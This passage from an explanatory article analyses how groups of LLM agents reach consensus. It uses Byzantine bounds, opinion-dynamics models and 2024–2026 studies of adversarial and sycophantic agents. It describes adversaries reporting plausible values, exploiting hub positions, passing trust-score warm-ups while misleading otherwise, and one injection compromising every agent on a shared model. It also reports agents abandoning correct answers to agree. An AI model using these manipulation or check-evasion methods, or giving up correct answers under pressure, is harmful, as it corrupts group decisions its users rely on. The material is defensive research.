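Eight of the fifteen evaluators were still honest at that point, which is a majority. But the bound for the geometric median given earlier loosens as the majority narrows, and here it allows an error of up to 15 times the spread of the honest scores. A majority this narrow protects the group only if the honest evaluators nearly agree. Their scores differed a lot, so on a limited scale the bound offered no practical protection.

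The honest evaluators' own scores were a further weakness. On the same question, one worker's wrong answer got a combined score of 83.0, while another worker's correct answer got 55.6. Six of the eight honest evaluators scored the wrong answer higher, and the other two scored the two equally. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored the wrong answer 100, its highest score for any answer.

The adversarial answers were also easy to recognise, because the experimenters had inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random. A well-written wrong answer would probably get higher scores from honest evaluators, so fewer adversarial evaluators would be needed to make it win.

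### Lies inside the honest range

An adversarial agent doesn't need extreme reports to influence the result. Suppose the honest agents again hold 40, 48 and 56, and the fourth agent tells everyone 56. Each honest agent drops a 40 and a 56, averages 48 and 56, and gets 52. They reach exact agreement in one round on a cap within the honest range. If the fourth agent had reported 40, they would have agreed on 44. By reporting a value between 40 and 56, the adversary can set the cap anywhere from 44 to 52, and the result will still pass every test of agreement and validity.

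The adversary can also slow the agents down with plausible numbers. If it tells one agent 56 and the others 40, their new values are the same as when it sent 100 and 0, because trimming keeps the more extreme reports from having any extra effect. Under Dolev and colleagues' method, the spread still halves, so the agents eventually converge. Anand and Pappas's agents had no such guarantee, since they chose their own numbers after filtering. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary proposing values inside the honest range might evade the filter, but they didn't test one.

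The damage an adversary can do depends on how far apart the honest agents start. If they hold 47, 48 and 49, the adversary can only move the result between 47.5 and 48.5. If the honest agents start far apart, the group may want to find out why its members disagree before it relies on trimming.

### Operators and models that control several agents

The condition N ≥ 3B + 1 counts agents, but a single operator may run several of them. Six honest agents can withstand two adversarial ones but not three, because the group would then have nine members and need ten. One hostile operator can therefore exceed the limit by running three agents. To the honest agents, a traitor with several identities looks the same as several traitors. In the proof for larger groups, one general similarly simulates many others.

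Signatures don't solve this problem, because an operator can create a separate signing key for each of its agents. If new agents are free to join, the operator can add more until they exceed the limit. A group that expects hostile operators should admit a fixed number of agents from each verified operator, and choose B based on how many operators might be hostile and how many agents each of them runs.

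Agents with different operators may still run on the same model. If hidden instructions in a document take over one agent, they may also take over every other agent on that model that reads the document. If twelve agents are split evenly among three models, one successful attack could produce four adversarial agents, and a group needs at least thirteen agents to withstand four. Adding agents in equal numbers to the same three models doesn't help, because one attack could still take over a third of the group. A group split evenly among four models can withstand an attack that takes over every agent on any one model.

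This calculation assumes that the models fail independently. Kohli's nine models from seven developers shared so many errors that they counted as only about two independent voters. If an attack or a misleading document affects several models in the same way, an estimate of B that treats each agent as a separate risk will be too low, and a group that seems large enough may already be over its limit.

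## Running the discussion: when opinions converge and who moves them

Dolev and colleagues' agents are sure to converge because each one trims and averages by the same rule. Agents that discuss a decision in ordinary language have no such rule, so each reads the others' positions and arguments and decides for itself how far to move. Researchers long ago developed simple models of this process to explain how people influence one another. These models help predict when a discussion will end in agreement and how much each participant will contribute to the result.

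### Repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the simplest of these models in 1974. In every round, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the group's current opinions, usually including its own. The weights represent how much each member influences the agent. An agent's weights add up to 1 and stay the same from round to round.

Suppose two agents, P and Q, start with caps of 40 and 60. P weights its own cap at 0.8 and Q's at 0.2, while Q weights its own cap at 0.6 and P's at 0.4.

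| | P | Q | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| After one round | 44 | 52 | 8 |
| After two rounds | 45.6 | 48.8 | 3.2 |
| After three rounds | 46.2 | 47.5 | 1.3 |

They are closing in on 46.7, which is nearer to P's starting cap because Q gives P's cap twice as much weight as P gives Q's. P's starting cap therefore has a share of two thirds in the final value and Q's a share of one third, and 2/3 × 40 + 1/3 × 60 = 46.7. The same calculation gives 46.7 with the caps after one round, 44 and 52, and after every later round, so the two can only agree on that value.

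In a larger group, each starting opinion also has a fixed share in the final value. To find an agent's share, we multiply each weight it receives, including the weight it gives itself, by the share of the agent giving that weight, then add up the results. For P, this is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3, which is again 2/3. Weight from an influential agent therefore adds more to an agent's share than the same weight from an agent that the others ignore.

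*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that together guarantee agreement. Every agent's opinion must be able to reach every other agent, directly or through others, and at least one agent must keep some weight on its own opinion.

The weights also determine how fast opinions converge. The gap between P and Q shrinks to 0.4 of its size in each round. In larger groups, disagreement also eventually shrinks by a steady factor each round, called the second-largest eigenvalue of the weights. If this factor is 0.9, disagreement takes six or seven rounds to halve. The factor is generally smaller, and agreement faster, when each agent hears from more of the others.

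### Agents that swap positions

If P and Q each adopt the other's cap, P moves to 60 and Q to 40. They swap back in the next round and keep swapping forever. Each takes the other's opinion into account, but neither gives any weight to its own, so the second condition fails.

The same thing can happen with a leader. Suppose a leader at 40 adopts the average of two other agents, both at 60, while each of them adopts the leader's cap. The leader moves to 60 and the others move to 40, then they all switch back in the next round.

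P and Q will converge if each keeps a weight of only 0.1 on its own cap. They still change sides every round, but the gap shrinks to 80% of its previous size each time. Taking turns also works. If P moves to 60 before Q replies, they already agree when Q's turn comes.

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, saw such swapping in an early experiment with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 100. The agents had to reach the same number but weren't told how. Most often, an agent moved to the average of all the current numbers. Across 2,400 runs with two to eight agents, the final number was usually close to the starting average, and larger groups landed closer to it.

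Some agents left their own number out when they averaged. In a pair, this means the two agents swap numbers. In a group of ten, it does little harm, because if each agent averages the other nine, the difference between any two shrinks to a ninth in one round. Agents told to be suggestible tended to oscillate in pairs but often agreed in groups of ten. Chen and colleagues attribute this to agents moving to where most of the others already were.

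They also told some agents to be stubborn. A suggestible agent paired with a stubborn one gradually moved to the stubborn agent's number. Two stubborn agents waited for each other to give way. In groups of ten with several stubborn agents, the others sometimes gathered around different stubborn agents, and the group split into separate clusters that no longer moved. A mistake could also move the group. In one run, an agent wrongly concluded that all the others were about to move to 81 and went there itself, and the others gradually followed.

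### One agent that never moves

Suppose six of the seven agents setting the spending cap start at 40, 44, 46, 48, 50 and 52, and the seventh stays at 100. In every round, each of the six moves to the plain average of all seven positions.

| Rounds | Position of the six |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.3 |
| 5 | 75.3 |
| 10 | 88.6 |
| 20 | 97.6 |

After the first round, the six agree on 54.3, because they have all averaged the same seven numbers. That is also the cap under a single average. In each further round they move a seventh of the remaining distance to 100, so the discussion gives the seventh agent far more power than one average does. In DeGroot's terms, no other agent influences the seventh, so its share in the final value is 1 and everyone else's is 0.

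Giving the seventh agent less weight only delays this. If each of the six gives it a weight of 1%, one round of averaging moves them by less than a point. They still end up at 100 if the discussion has no time limit, but the remaining distance takes about 69 rounds to halve. If the six instead took the median in each round, or dropped the highest and lowest reports as in the previous section, they would stay at 48. These results are the same whether the seventh agent is hostile or sincere.

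### Holding on to a starting opinion

The six agents are easy to move because they keep no memory of their starting opinions. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen (1990) extended DeGroot's model so that each agent's new opinion is a mixture of its starting opinion and the average of the current ones. The weight on the starting opinion is the agent's stubbornness, and it stays the same throughout the discussion.

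If each of the six has a stubbornness of 0.2, the seventh agent can no longer pull them all the way to 100. Let m be the average at which they settle. Their starting average is 46.7, and the average of all seven positions is (6m + 100) / 7. Therefore

m = 0.2 × 46.7 + 0.8 × (6m + 100) / 7

which gives an m of about 66. The six don't all hold that value. The agent that started at 40 settles at 64.7 and the one that started at 52 settles at 67.1, and further discussion won't bring them any closer. The table shows the result for other degrees of stubbornness.

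| Weight on the starting cap | Average of the six | Gap between the highest and lowest of the six |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 76.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 66.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 53.3 | 6 |
| 1 | 46.7 | 12 |

Whatever makes the agents harder to manipulate also makes it harder for them to agree, even without an adversary. If the seventh agent instead had an ideal of 56 and all seven had a stubbornness of 0.2, they would settle on different caps ranging from 46.4 to 49.6.

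The group can close the gap by taking the median of the final positions. With a weight of 0.5, the six end up between 50 and 56, and the median of all seven positions is 54. But the median of the original seven reports was 48, so the discussion still moved the result 6 points toward the agent at 100. A group that only needs to combine preferences would do better to take the median before anyone speaks. Discussion is worth the risk when the agents may have facts to share, such as the signed contract that only one of them had seen.

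Some stubbornness also limits the damage from small distortions in what agents write and read. In experiments with models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that an opinion changed somewhat when an agent put it into words and software read it back. These changes built up into a confident but wrong consensus in groups that averaged freely, while groups whose agents held on to their starting opinions moved much less. But a mistaken agent also holds on to its opinion, and the more stubborn it is, the further it pulls the others towards its mistake.

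### Ignoring distant opinions

Groups can also stay divided without any stubborn agents. In the bounded confidence model of Hegselmann and Krause (2002), each agent averages only the opinions within a certain distance of its own.

Suppose seven agents hold caps of 40, 42, 44, 46, 60, 62 and 64, and each moves to the average of the caps within 10 points of its own. After one round, the first four are at 43 and the other three are at 62. The two clusters are now 19 points apart, so they no longer affect each other and the group never agrees, even though every agent can read every message.

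Bounded confidence gives some protection against extreme opinions. With the same limit of 10 points, the six agents from the earlier example would ignore the seventh agent's 100 and settle at about 46.7. If the seventh agent stayed at 56 instead, some of the six would be within 10 points of it and would move towards it. They would bring the rest within range, and all six would end up at 56.

### How well the models fit language-model agents

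Agents that write arguments to each other don't calculate averages, so averaging models may not describe them. Several research groups tested this in 2026 and reached different conclusions.

Yazici and colleagues had 20 agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, discuss topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. They told most of the agents how much weight to give their own previous opinion and their neighbours'. A separate model scored each message by how strongly it supported or opposed the topic.

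DeGroot's model predicted the speed of agreement well. Disagreement halved in about the number of rounds that the network and the weights implied. But the model didn't predict what the agents would agree on. When Yazici and colleagues sorted the final opinions into for, neutral and against, the prediction was right 32% of the time, about the same as guessing. Groups that started mostly in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while groups that started against it tended to stay against it. Groups discussing veganism leaned in favour of it.

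In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of leaning more closely in discussions among 30 agents on climate change, vaccines and gun control, using models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fitted eight versions of the classical models to some of the discussions and tested them on others. The largest improvement came from adding a pull towards one opinion that depends on the language model and the topic, but not on the agents' starting opinions. This reduced the error in the group's predicted average opinion by up to 88%.

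The pull had a weight of 0.17 to 0.37 per time step. If agents give such an opinion a weight of 0.2 in each round and the remaining 0.8 to the group's average, the influence of their starting opinions falls by a fifth per round, leaving about 11% after ten rounds. This would explain why Yazici and colleagues could predict how fast opinions converged but not where they ended up.

Stubbornness hardly mattered in these discussions. The weight on the starting opinion never exceeded 0.04, even though the instructions kept repeating each agent's starting stance. A preference for similar opinions, a gradual form of bounded confidence, changed the error by a few percent at most. Probine and colleagues mention that Ju and colleagues (2024) found a good fit for Hegselmann and Krause's model, but only for single steps. Probine and colleagues also warn that the pull may partly reflect how they measured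 opinions, since they inferred each one from the wording of a post.

The classical models did better in He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*. Five agents running on the same model spent 20 rounds discussing what kind of person "Noah" was, a topic made up so that the models would have no prior view. DeGroot's model matched the discussion among DeepSeek V3 agents almost perfectly, with a total squared error of 0.009, but the error for Mistral Large agents was 1.10. In a second set of discussions, where agents could see their first message again in each round, Friedkin and Johnsen's model also fitted DeepSeek best and Mistral worst.

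This is a lenient test, because He and colleagues measured the fit on the same discussions they used to choose the weights. With five agents, there are 20 free weights, and once the agents nearly agree, almost any weights will fit. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) disputes their conclusion and reports that only some model families keep their opinions within the range of the starting opinions, as the Friedkin-Johnsen model requires.

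Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, also found that Friedkin and Johnsen's model fit well. Their agents discussed multiple-choice questions while one agent argued for a wrong answer. The model accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs, depending on the language model and the set of questions. When they fitted it to the rounds up to seven and used it to predict rounds eight to ten, it accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation. Most discussions had settled by then, which makes the last rounds easier to predict than the first.

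Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from what their agents discussed. Chen and colleagues used meaningless numbers, and He and colleagues used an invented person. In both cases the agents had only one another's positions to go on, and averaging described many of the discussions well. On Bitcoin and vaccines, however, a language model already has leanings from its training. The studies also set different standards, since matching a finished discussion is easier than predicting where a new one will end. Someone planning a discussion can use these models of opinion change to estimate how many rounds it needs, but should run it several times from different starting positions to find out where it tends to end.

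*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) questions the assumption that agents average opinions. The study measured how agents on eight small models, with up to 9 billion parameters, changed their confidence in a claim after hearing another agent's. Each change can be expressed as a weight. If an agent at 40% hears 60% and moves to 45%, it has covered a quarter of the distance, so the weight is 0.25. If it moves away to 38%, the weight is −0.1. Dhayalkar found negative weights, which none of the classical models allows. Bounded confidence doesn't solve this, because it only changes which opinions an agent averages. The weight also depended on how the other agent phrased its message, so two groups with identical networks and starting opinions can reach different final opinions.

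Dhayalkar also simulated groups of 10,000 agents and found that the network explained almost none of the variation in their final opinions. This is compatible with Yazici and colleagues' finding that the network affects how fast agents agree, because speed and final opinion are different outcomes.

### Persuasion in debates

An agent that never changes its opinion can also argue for it, and its arguments may lead the others to give that opinion more weight. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, using three-round debates among three agents. One agent defended a wrong answer throughout, and a majority vote at the end decided the group's answer. In a group this small, the adversarial agent needs to persuade only one of the others to have a majority.

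The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. With GPT-3.5, the majority's accuracy fell by 20 to 30 percentage points between the first round and the last, and more agents sided with the adversary as the debate went on. GPT-4o was the most resistant of the five models. Its accuracy fell by about 6 points on two of the tests and rose on the other two, and agreement with the adversary declined on all four. These models are now old, but the comparison suggests that some models are much easier to talk out of a correct answer than others.

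Abedini and colleagues summarise two studies from 2025 that describe other ways the damage spreads. *When Allies Turn Foes* (Zhang and colleagues) found that false claims could spread through a team like rumours and disrupt its consensus. Pengfei He and colleagues showed that someone who intercepts messages between two agents can steer the group's decision. The digital signatures described in the previous section would expose any changes to those messages.

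Abedini and colleagues' experiments are more recent and larger. In the main tests, six agents discussed a question for ten rounds, and one of them defended a wrong answer that the experimenters had picked at random. The tests used 100 common-sense questions and 100 that asked which software tool suited a request. The agents ran on one of six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B.

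The main measure was a takeover rate, the share of honest agents that began with the correct answer and ended with a wrong one. It covered only questions that all the honest agents got right without an adversary. This rate depended heavily on the adversary's place in the network.

| Position of the adversarial agent | Average takeover rate |
|---|---|
| At the hub of a star, where the other agents hear only the hub | 65% |
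| In a network where every agent hears every other | 33% |
| At the edge of a star with an honest hub | 24% |

Without an adversary, between 0% and 14% of honest agents changed from a correct answer to a wrong one, depending on the model and the questions.

Friedkin and Johnsen's model predicts the same order. In the spending-cap example with a stubbornness of 0.2, the six honest agents settle at about 66 if everyone hears everyone. If the agent at 100 is the hub of a star, they settle at about 89. If it is at the edge and the honest hub listens equally to all its neighbours, they settle between 57 and 61, depending on which honest agent is the hub. Systems in which a root agent coordinates several subagents are often star-shaped, so the root agent needs the most protection.

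A star network can fail even when its hub is honest. In one discussion among Gemini agents, a user wanted to send a text message, and all five honest agents chose the right tool at first. The adversary, at the edge of the star, argued for a tool called petFood. The hub switched to petFood after one round and the other four honest agents after two, and the group remained unanimous until the end.

### Making agents harder to persuade

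The Friedkin-Johnsen model suggests three ways to limit an adversary: make the honest agents more stubborn, add more of them, or give the adversary less weight. Abedini and colleagues tested all three.

Instructions that made agents less agreeable often helped, but not always. When the adversary was at the hub, highly agreeable agents on GPT-OSS-120B gave up correct answers to common-sense questions 99% of the time, compared with 31% for moderately agreeable ones. When all the agents could hear one another, the highly agreeable agents did slightly better (5% compared with 13%), probably because they also followed the other honest agents, most of whom were right. Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model, remained vulnerable whatever the instructions.

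Increasing the group from four agents to eight generally lowered the takeover rate, though it helped less against an adversary at the hub. But Amayuelas and colleagues found that adding agents or rounds made little difference. Stubbornness may partly explain why the results differ. Suppose 60 honest agents with an average cap of 46.7 face one agent that stays at 100, and everyone hears everyone. The 60 settle at about 50 if their stubbornness is 0.2, but with no stubbornness they still end up at 100, though more slowly than a smaller group would.

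Adding honest agents also helps less if the adversary is persuasive enough to keep a large share of everyone's attention. In the group of seven, with a stubbornness of 0.2, the adversary at 100 accounts for 45% of the final average when each of the other agents gives it a seventh (about 14%) of its attention. If the adversary can raise that share to 18%, it accounts for half of the final average.

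To reduce the adversary's influence, Abedini and colleagues gave each agent a trust score based on how accurate its answers were before it heard the others. They showed these scores next to the agents' messages and told the agents to rely mainly on those with the highest scores. In one version, ten warm-up questions set the scores, which then stayed fixed. In another, all agents started with the same score, which was updated on a random fifth of the questions. A third version combined the two.

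The table shows takeover rates for the five models in this test. In the last two columns, the adversary knew which questions were part of the warm-up and answered those correctly.

| Model | No scores | Random checks | Warm-up | Warm-up, adversary prepared | Warm-up and random checks, adversary prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
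| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Against an unprepared adversary, the warm-up helped every model, and random checks helped all but MiniMax, whose takeover rate rose. The unprepared adversary was easy to catch because it defended a wrong answer every time, so its measured accuracy was zero. Past accuracy was therefore a much better guide here than it was for Kohli's panel of honest judges.

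Fixed scores were worse than no scores against a prepared adversary. The adversary earned a high score in the warm-up, and the honest agents then followed it because they had instructions to trust agents with high scores. Adding random checks undid much of the damage, but only Ministral and Qwen had a lower takeover rate than without scores.

The scores have other drawbacks. Someone has to run the system centrally and supply questions with known answers, whereas Abedini and colleagues theorize about open networks that nobody controls. They acknowledge that an adversary may want to influence only certain decisions and behave well on everything the checks cover. The takeover rate also leaves out agents that started with a wrong answer, so it doesn't measure whether the scores made them less likely to learn from a less trusted agent that was right. Preferences have no correct answers, so groups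 still have to settle them with a median, a trimming rule or a limit on the number of rounds.

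## Watching for opinions that drift

A group of honest agents can also reach a bad consensus. Suppose the seven agents start with caps from 40 to 56, with a midpoint of 48, and agree on 55 after ten rounds of discussion. The move from 48 to 55 might be an improvement if one of them had produced a signed contract, but if nobody produced any new evidence, the group has drifted.

Drift has several causes. By chance, the agents may have heard one opinion more than another in the early rounds, or some may have given up their positions to reach agreement. The model they run on may be biased towards a particular answer. Opinions may also change slightly each time one agent writes them down and another reads them. All of these causes can produce the same final cap of 55, but they have different remedies.

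### Debate as counting

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models debate as counting. Each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer, and the chance that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. After each round, it adds one to the matching tally for every answer it heard, including its own.

Suppose five agents each start with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Each agent's belief in the right answer is 3/5, so it gives that answer with probability 0.6. They all hear the same five answers and update their tallies in the same way.

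| Right answers among the five | Chance | New tally | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3 to 7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 8% | 4 to 6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23% | 5 to 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 35% | 6 to 4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 26% | 7 to 3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 8% | 8 to 2 | 0.8 |

On average, three of the five answers are right, which leaves the belief at 0.6. The expected belief also stays the same for other starting values. If an agent has a total tally of n and a belief of p, and hears m answers that are each right with probability p, its expected new belief is (np + mp) / (n + m), which equals p. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

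The group's belief can still move far from 0.6 in a single debate. If it falls to 0.5 in the first round, it has no tendency to return to 0.6, because the expected belief is now 0.5. The early rounds matter most, since each new answer counts for less as the tallies grow. The first round can move the belief from 0.6 to between 0.3 and 0.8, but if it stays at 0.6, the second can only move it to between 0.4 and 0.73. If the debate went on indefinitely, the belief would typically end up about 0.17 above or below 0.6.

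This drift makes a vote slightly less accurate. Before any debate, a majority of the five agents is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, it is right 66.7% of the time, although each agent on its own is still right 60% of the time. The majority does worse because the agents' answers now depend on the same first-round answers, and voting works best when errors are independent.

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it hears, as it does when identical agents all hear one another. More importantly, the agents in the model only count answers. If they also weighed arguments, and the argument for the right answer were more convincing than the argument for the wrong one, the expected belief in the right answer would rise. Experiments can test whether this happens in real debates.

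### What debate adds to a vote

Choi and colleagues compared debate with a simple vote on seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. Each group had five agents running on the same small model. The table shows the average scores, using the form of debate that did best after two rounds.

| Model | One agent | Vote, no debate | Two rounds of debate, then a vote | Five rounds, then a vote |
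|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% | 67.5% |

Voting's lead with Qwen comes from a single test, arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time, compared with 76% after two rounds of debate. The averages on the other six tests were practically equal. With Llama, the vote also led on those six tests, by about 2 points. When Choi and colleagues tried groups of three GPT-4 agents on four of the tests, voting and debate differed by less than 2 points. The results are stronger evidence that debate often adds little to a vote than that voting is better.

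The agents' individual accuracy stayed almost level from the first round of debate to the fifth on most of the tests, as the theory predicts. But in formal logic, the Qwen agents' accuracy fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%. The figures also exclude the change between the agents' independent answers and the first round of debate. In arithmetic, Qwen agents scored 81.4% on their own but only 54.0% after one round. Chance can't plausibly explain a fall of 27 points, so something else was also changing the agents' answers.

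Choi and colleagues then changed the debate so that right answers would last longer than wrong ones. In one version, an agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised the Qwen groups' average after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%, well above the simple vote. But this version only works if someone already knows the right answer.

Two other versions were more practical. Agents in the first kept an answer that matched the previous round's majority, and agents in the second adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. These groups averaged 75.2% and 75.8%, better than ordinary debate but below the 76.9% from voting without debate. Debate can beat a vote when agents can check their answers, for example by repeating a calculation, running a program or looking up a document. The agents in Ruan and colleagues' example corrected the majority's answer of 17 because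 one of them found a mistake in its own arithmetic.

To tell whether opinions drifted by chance, an observer has to repeat the discussion from the same starting positions. If chance is the cause, the results scatter in both directions, but their average stays close to the starting average.

### Giving up a right answer to agree

If debates worked like Choi and colleagues' tallies, about as many answers would change from right to wrong as from wrong to right, though the rates could differ. For example, if 80 of 100 answers are right at first and eight change in each direction, the total stays at 80, but 10% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones have changed.

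Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that when AI agents debated, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, some with one model and some mixed. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three tests, debated for two rounds and then voted. The researchers repeated this five times and compared the final vote with a vote on the initial answers.

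| Test | Groups that did worse after debate | Groups that did better | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 10 | 0 | 8.0 points | none |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 3 | 12.0 points | 5.6 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4 | 6 | 6.8 points | 4.4 points |

The margins of error are around 2 points, so many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. But chance is unlikely to explain why all ten groups did worse on common sense. The largest fall, from 40% to 28%, was in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents. The scores of the groups with only GPT-4o-mini agents changed by less than 1 point on every test.

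Agents were less likely to abandon a right answer when more of the other agents shared it. Wynn and colleagues tried to stop agents from abandoning right answers by telling them that they would earn a reward for correct answers and should maximise it. This didn't significantly reduce the number of right answers they abandoned, and in many cases the number rose.

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, call this behaviour sycophancy, a tendency to agree too readily. They looked at questions on which the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right. The table shows how often groups without a judge ended with at least one agent not giving the right answer.

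| Group | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen3-32B agents | 63% | 82% |
| Two Llama 3.3-70B agents | 62% | 86% |
| Three Qwen3-32B agents | 32% | 43% |
| Three Llama 3.3-70B agents | 37% | 49% |

In the other direction, the whole group adopted the right answer in 14% to 68% of these cases. The measure counts disagreements that continued to the end as failures, so a failure doesn't mean that both agents in a pair adopted the wrong answer. This may partly explain why the pairs seem to do worse than chance, since two agents who settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would fail half the time. Groups of three also have an easier task when two of their members start out right.

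With a judge, disagreements can't last, so a failure means the judge chose a wrong answer. Judges failed in 37% to 46% of the initial disagreements between two agents on MMLU-Pro and 36% to 41% on CommonsenseQA. Yao and colleagues also gave each agent one of eight sets of instructions, ranging from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony above accuracy. Without a judge, groups did worst when every agent was highly agreeable and best when they mixed troublemakers and peacemakers.

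*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) uses logic puzzles to examine individual steps in a debate. The puzzles have four to nine characters, each of whom always tells the truth, always lies, or may do either. The agents first independently assign a role to every character. They then discuss one character at a time, and after each discussion every agent decides whether to change its assignment. Because each puzzle has a single solution, the experimenters can tell whether each change is an improvement.

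Wu and colleagues ran their agents on models such as GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pressure from a majority made agents less likely to correct mistakes independently. Groups did better when their members reasoned well and differed from one another, but showing agents one another's confidence or letting them choose the order of discussion helped little. The best predictor of improvement was whether agents changed their assignments in response to valid arguments.

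Majority pressure explains only part of the damage. If every agent adopted the initial majority's answer, the final vote would be just as accurate as the first. Majority pressure can therefore explain why a debate fails to improve on a vote, since a lone agent with the right answer gives in. A debate makes the result worse only if some agents leave a correct majority, or settle on a wrong answer when there was no initial majority. This fits Choi and colleagues' finding that agents did better than in an ordinary debate when they kept answers the majority shared.

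An experimenter can test whether agents respond to arguments or to the size of the majority by showing them the others' answers without the reasons. If they change their minds as often as they do when they see the reasons, the reasons probably have little influence. The experimenter can also reverse the majority. Suppose five agents start with a cap of 40 and two with 60, and in a second discussion two start with 40 and five with 60. A group that conforms will choose 40 the first time and 60 the second. If it chooses 60 both times, something other than the size of the majority favours 60.

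### A pull from the model's own view

Agents that only average or follow one another can't move outside the range of opinions they started with. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* describes discussions in which agents did. Three agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, and each gave probabilities for its five most likely diagnoses. The agents formed a ring, so each saw only its own previous answer and one neighbour's, and they revised their answers five times. In one discussion among Llama agents, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose to 0.93, although no agent had started above 0.60.

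The study proposes that each agent has a hidden anchor, an opinion towards which it keeps moving whatever its neighbour reports. In the ring, the equation is

new opinion = current opinion + α × (neighbour's opinion − current opinion) + β × (anchor − current opinion)

The weight α measures the neighbour's influence, and β measures the pull of the anchor. If β is 0, the agents average as in DeGroot's model. If the anchor is the agent's starting opinion, the equation becomes a version of Friedkin and Johnsen's model, but a hidden anchor can lie anywhere. Suppose all three agents start at 0.60, β is 0.34 and their anchors are at 0.90. The agents already agree, yet their opinions move to 0.70 after one round and 0.86 after five.

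Nobody can observe an anchor, so one could be chosen to fit almost any discussion after the fact. The experimenters therefore tested whether anchors could help predict new discussions. For each of ten diagnoses, they ran three discussions on each of three models, 90 in all. They estimated the weights and anchors from two discussions in each set of three and used them to predict how opinions would change in the third. A perfect prediction scores 1, one no better than always predicting the average change scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

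| | Llama 3.1-70B | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the starting range by more than 0.10 | 77% | 23% | 27% |
| Prediction score with a hidden anchor | 0.44 | 0.08 | −0.94 |
| Prediction score with averaging only | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Prediction score with the starting opinion as anchor | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Final diagnosis correct | 43% | 57% | 57% |

The hidden anchor predicted new discussions well only for Llama. The estimated pull was about equally strong for all three models (0.34 to 0.36), but Llama's anchors tended to be much further from its agents' starting opinions. The experimenters estimated the anchors from the agents' stated probabilities and didn't look for them inside the models.

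The 0.10 threshold also matters, because with a threshold of 0.02, about 75% of discussions left the starting range for every model. Chance can explain most of that, because the study compares the three starting opinions with fifteen later ones. If all eighteen were random draws from the same distribution, the highest would be among the later ones 83% of the time. A small move outside the starting range is therefore weak evidence of a pull, much weaker than a large move in the same direction every time.

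This drift helps when the model's own view is better than the agents' first answers, as in the COVID case, but does harm when the model has learned something false or out of date. The Llama agents shifted their opinions most but gave the fewest correct final diagnoses, so a large shift doesn't show that the group is getting closer to the truth.

For preferences, the pull has no such justification. If seven agents with ideals from 40 to 56 agree on 65 because their model defaults to that as a typical budget, the result violates convex-hull validity and gives none of the teams what they want. The sign of such a pull is that the group ends near the same value from very different starting positions. Probine and colleagues found a similar pull in discussions of climate change and vaccines, and it depended on the model and the topic.

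### Small distortions that add up

Even if a model has no view on a topic, it may change opinions as it passes them on. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* measured this by storing each agent's opinion as a number outside the language model. The agents discussed whether an invented town should expand its railway or keep its roads, and an opinion of 1 meant complete support for rail. Software translated the number into a phrase such as "genuinely torn and balanced", and the model wrote a comment of one or two sentences to match. The same model, in a separate role, then read the comment and estimated how much support for rail it expressed. The other agents used that estimate to update their opinions.

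Groups of 20 agents started with an average opinion of 0.50 and spoke for 20 rounds. When the agents put almost no weight on their starting opinions, the agents within each group nearly agreed, but different groups settled on very different values.

| Model | Final opinion | How comments changed opinions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.50 | Exaggerated support for both sides |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.44 | Exaggerated support for both sides |
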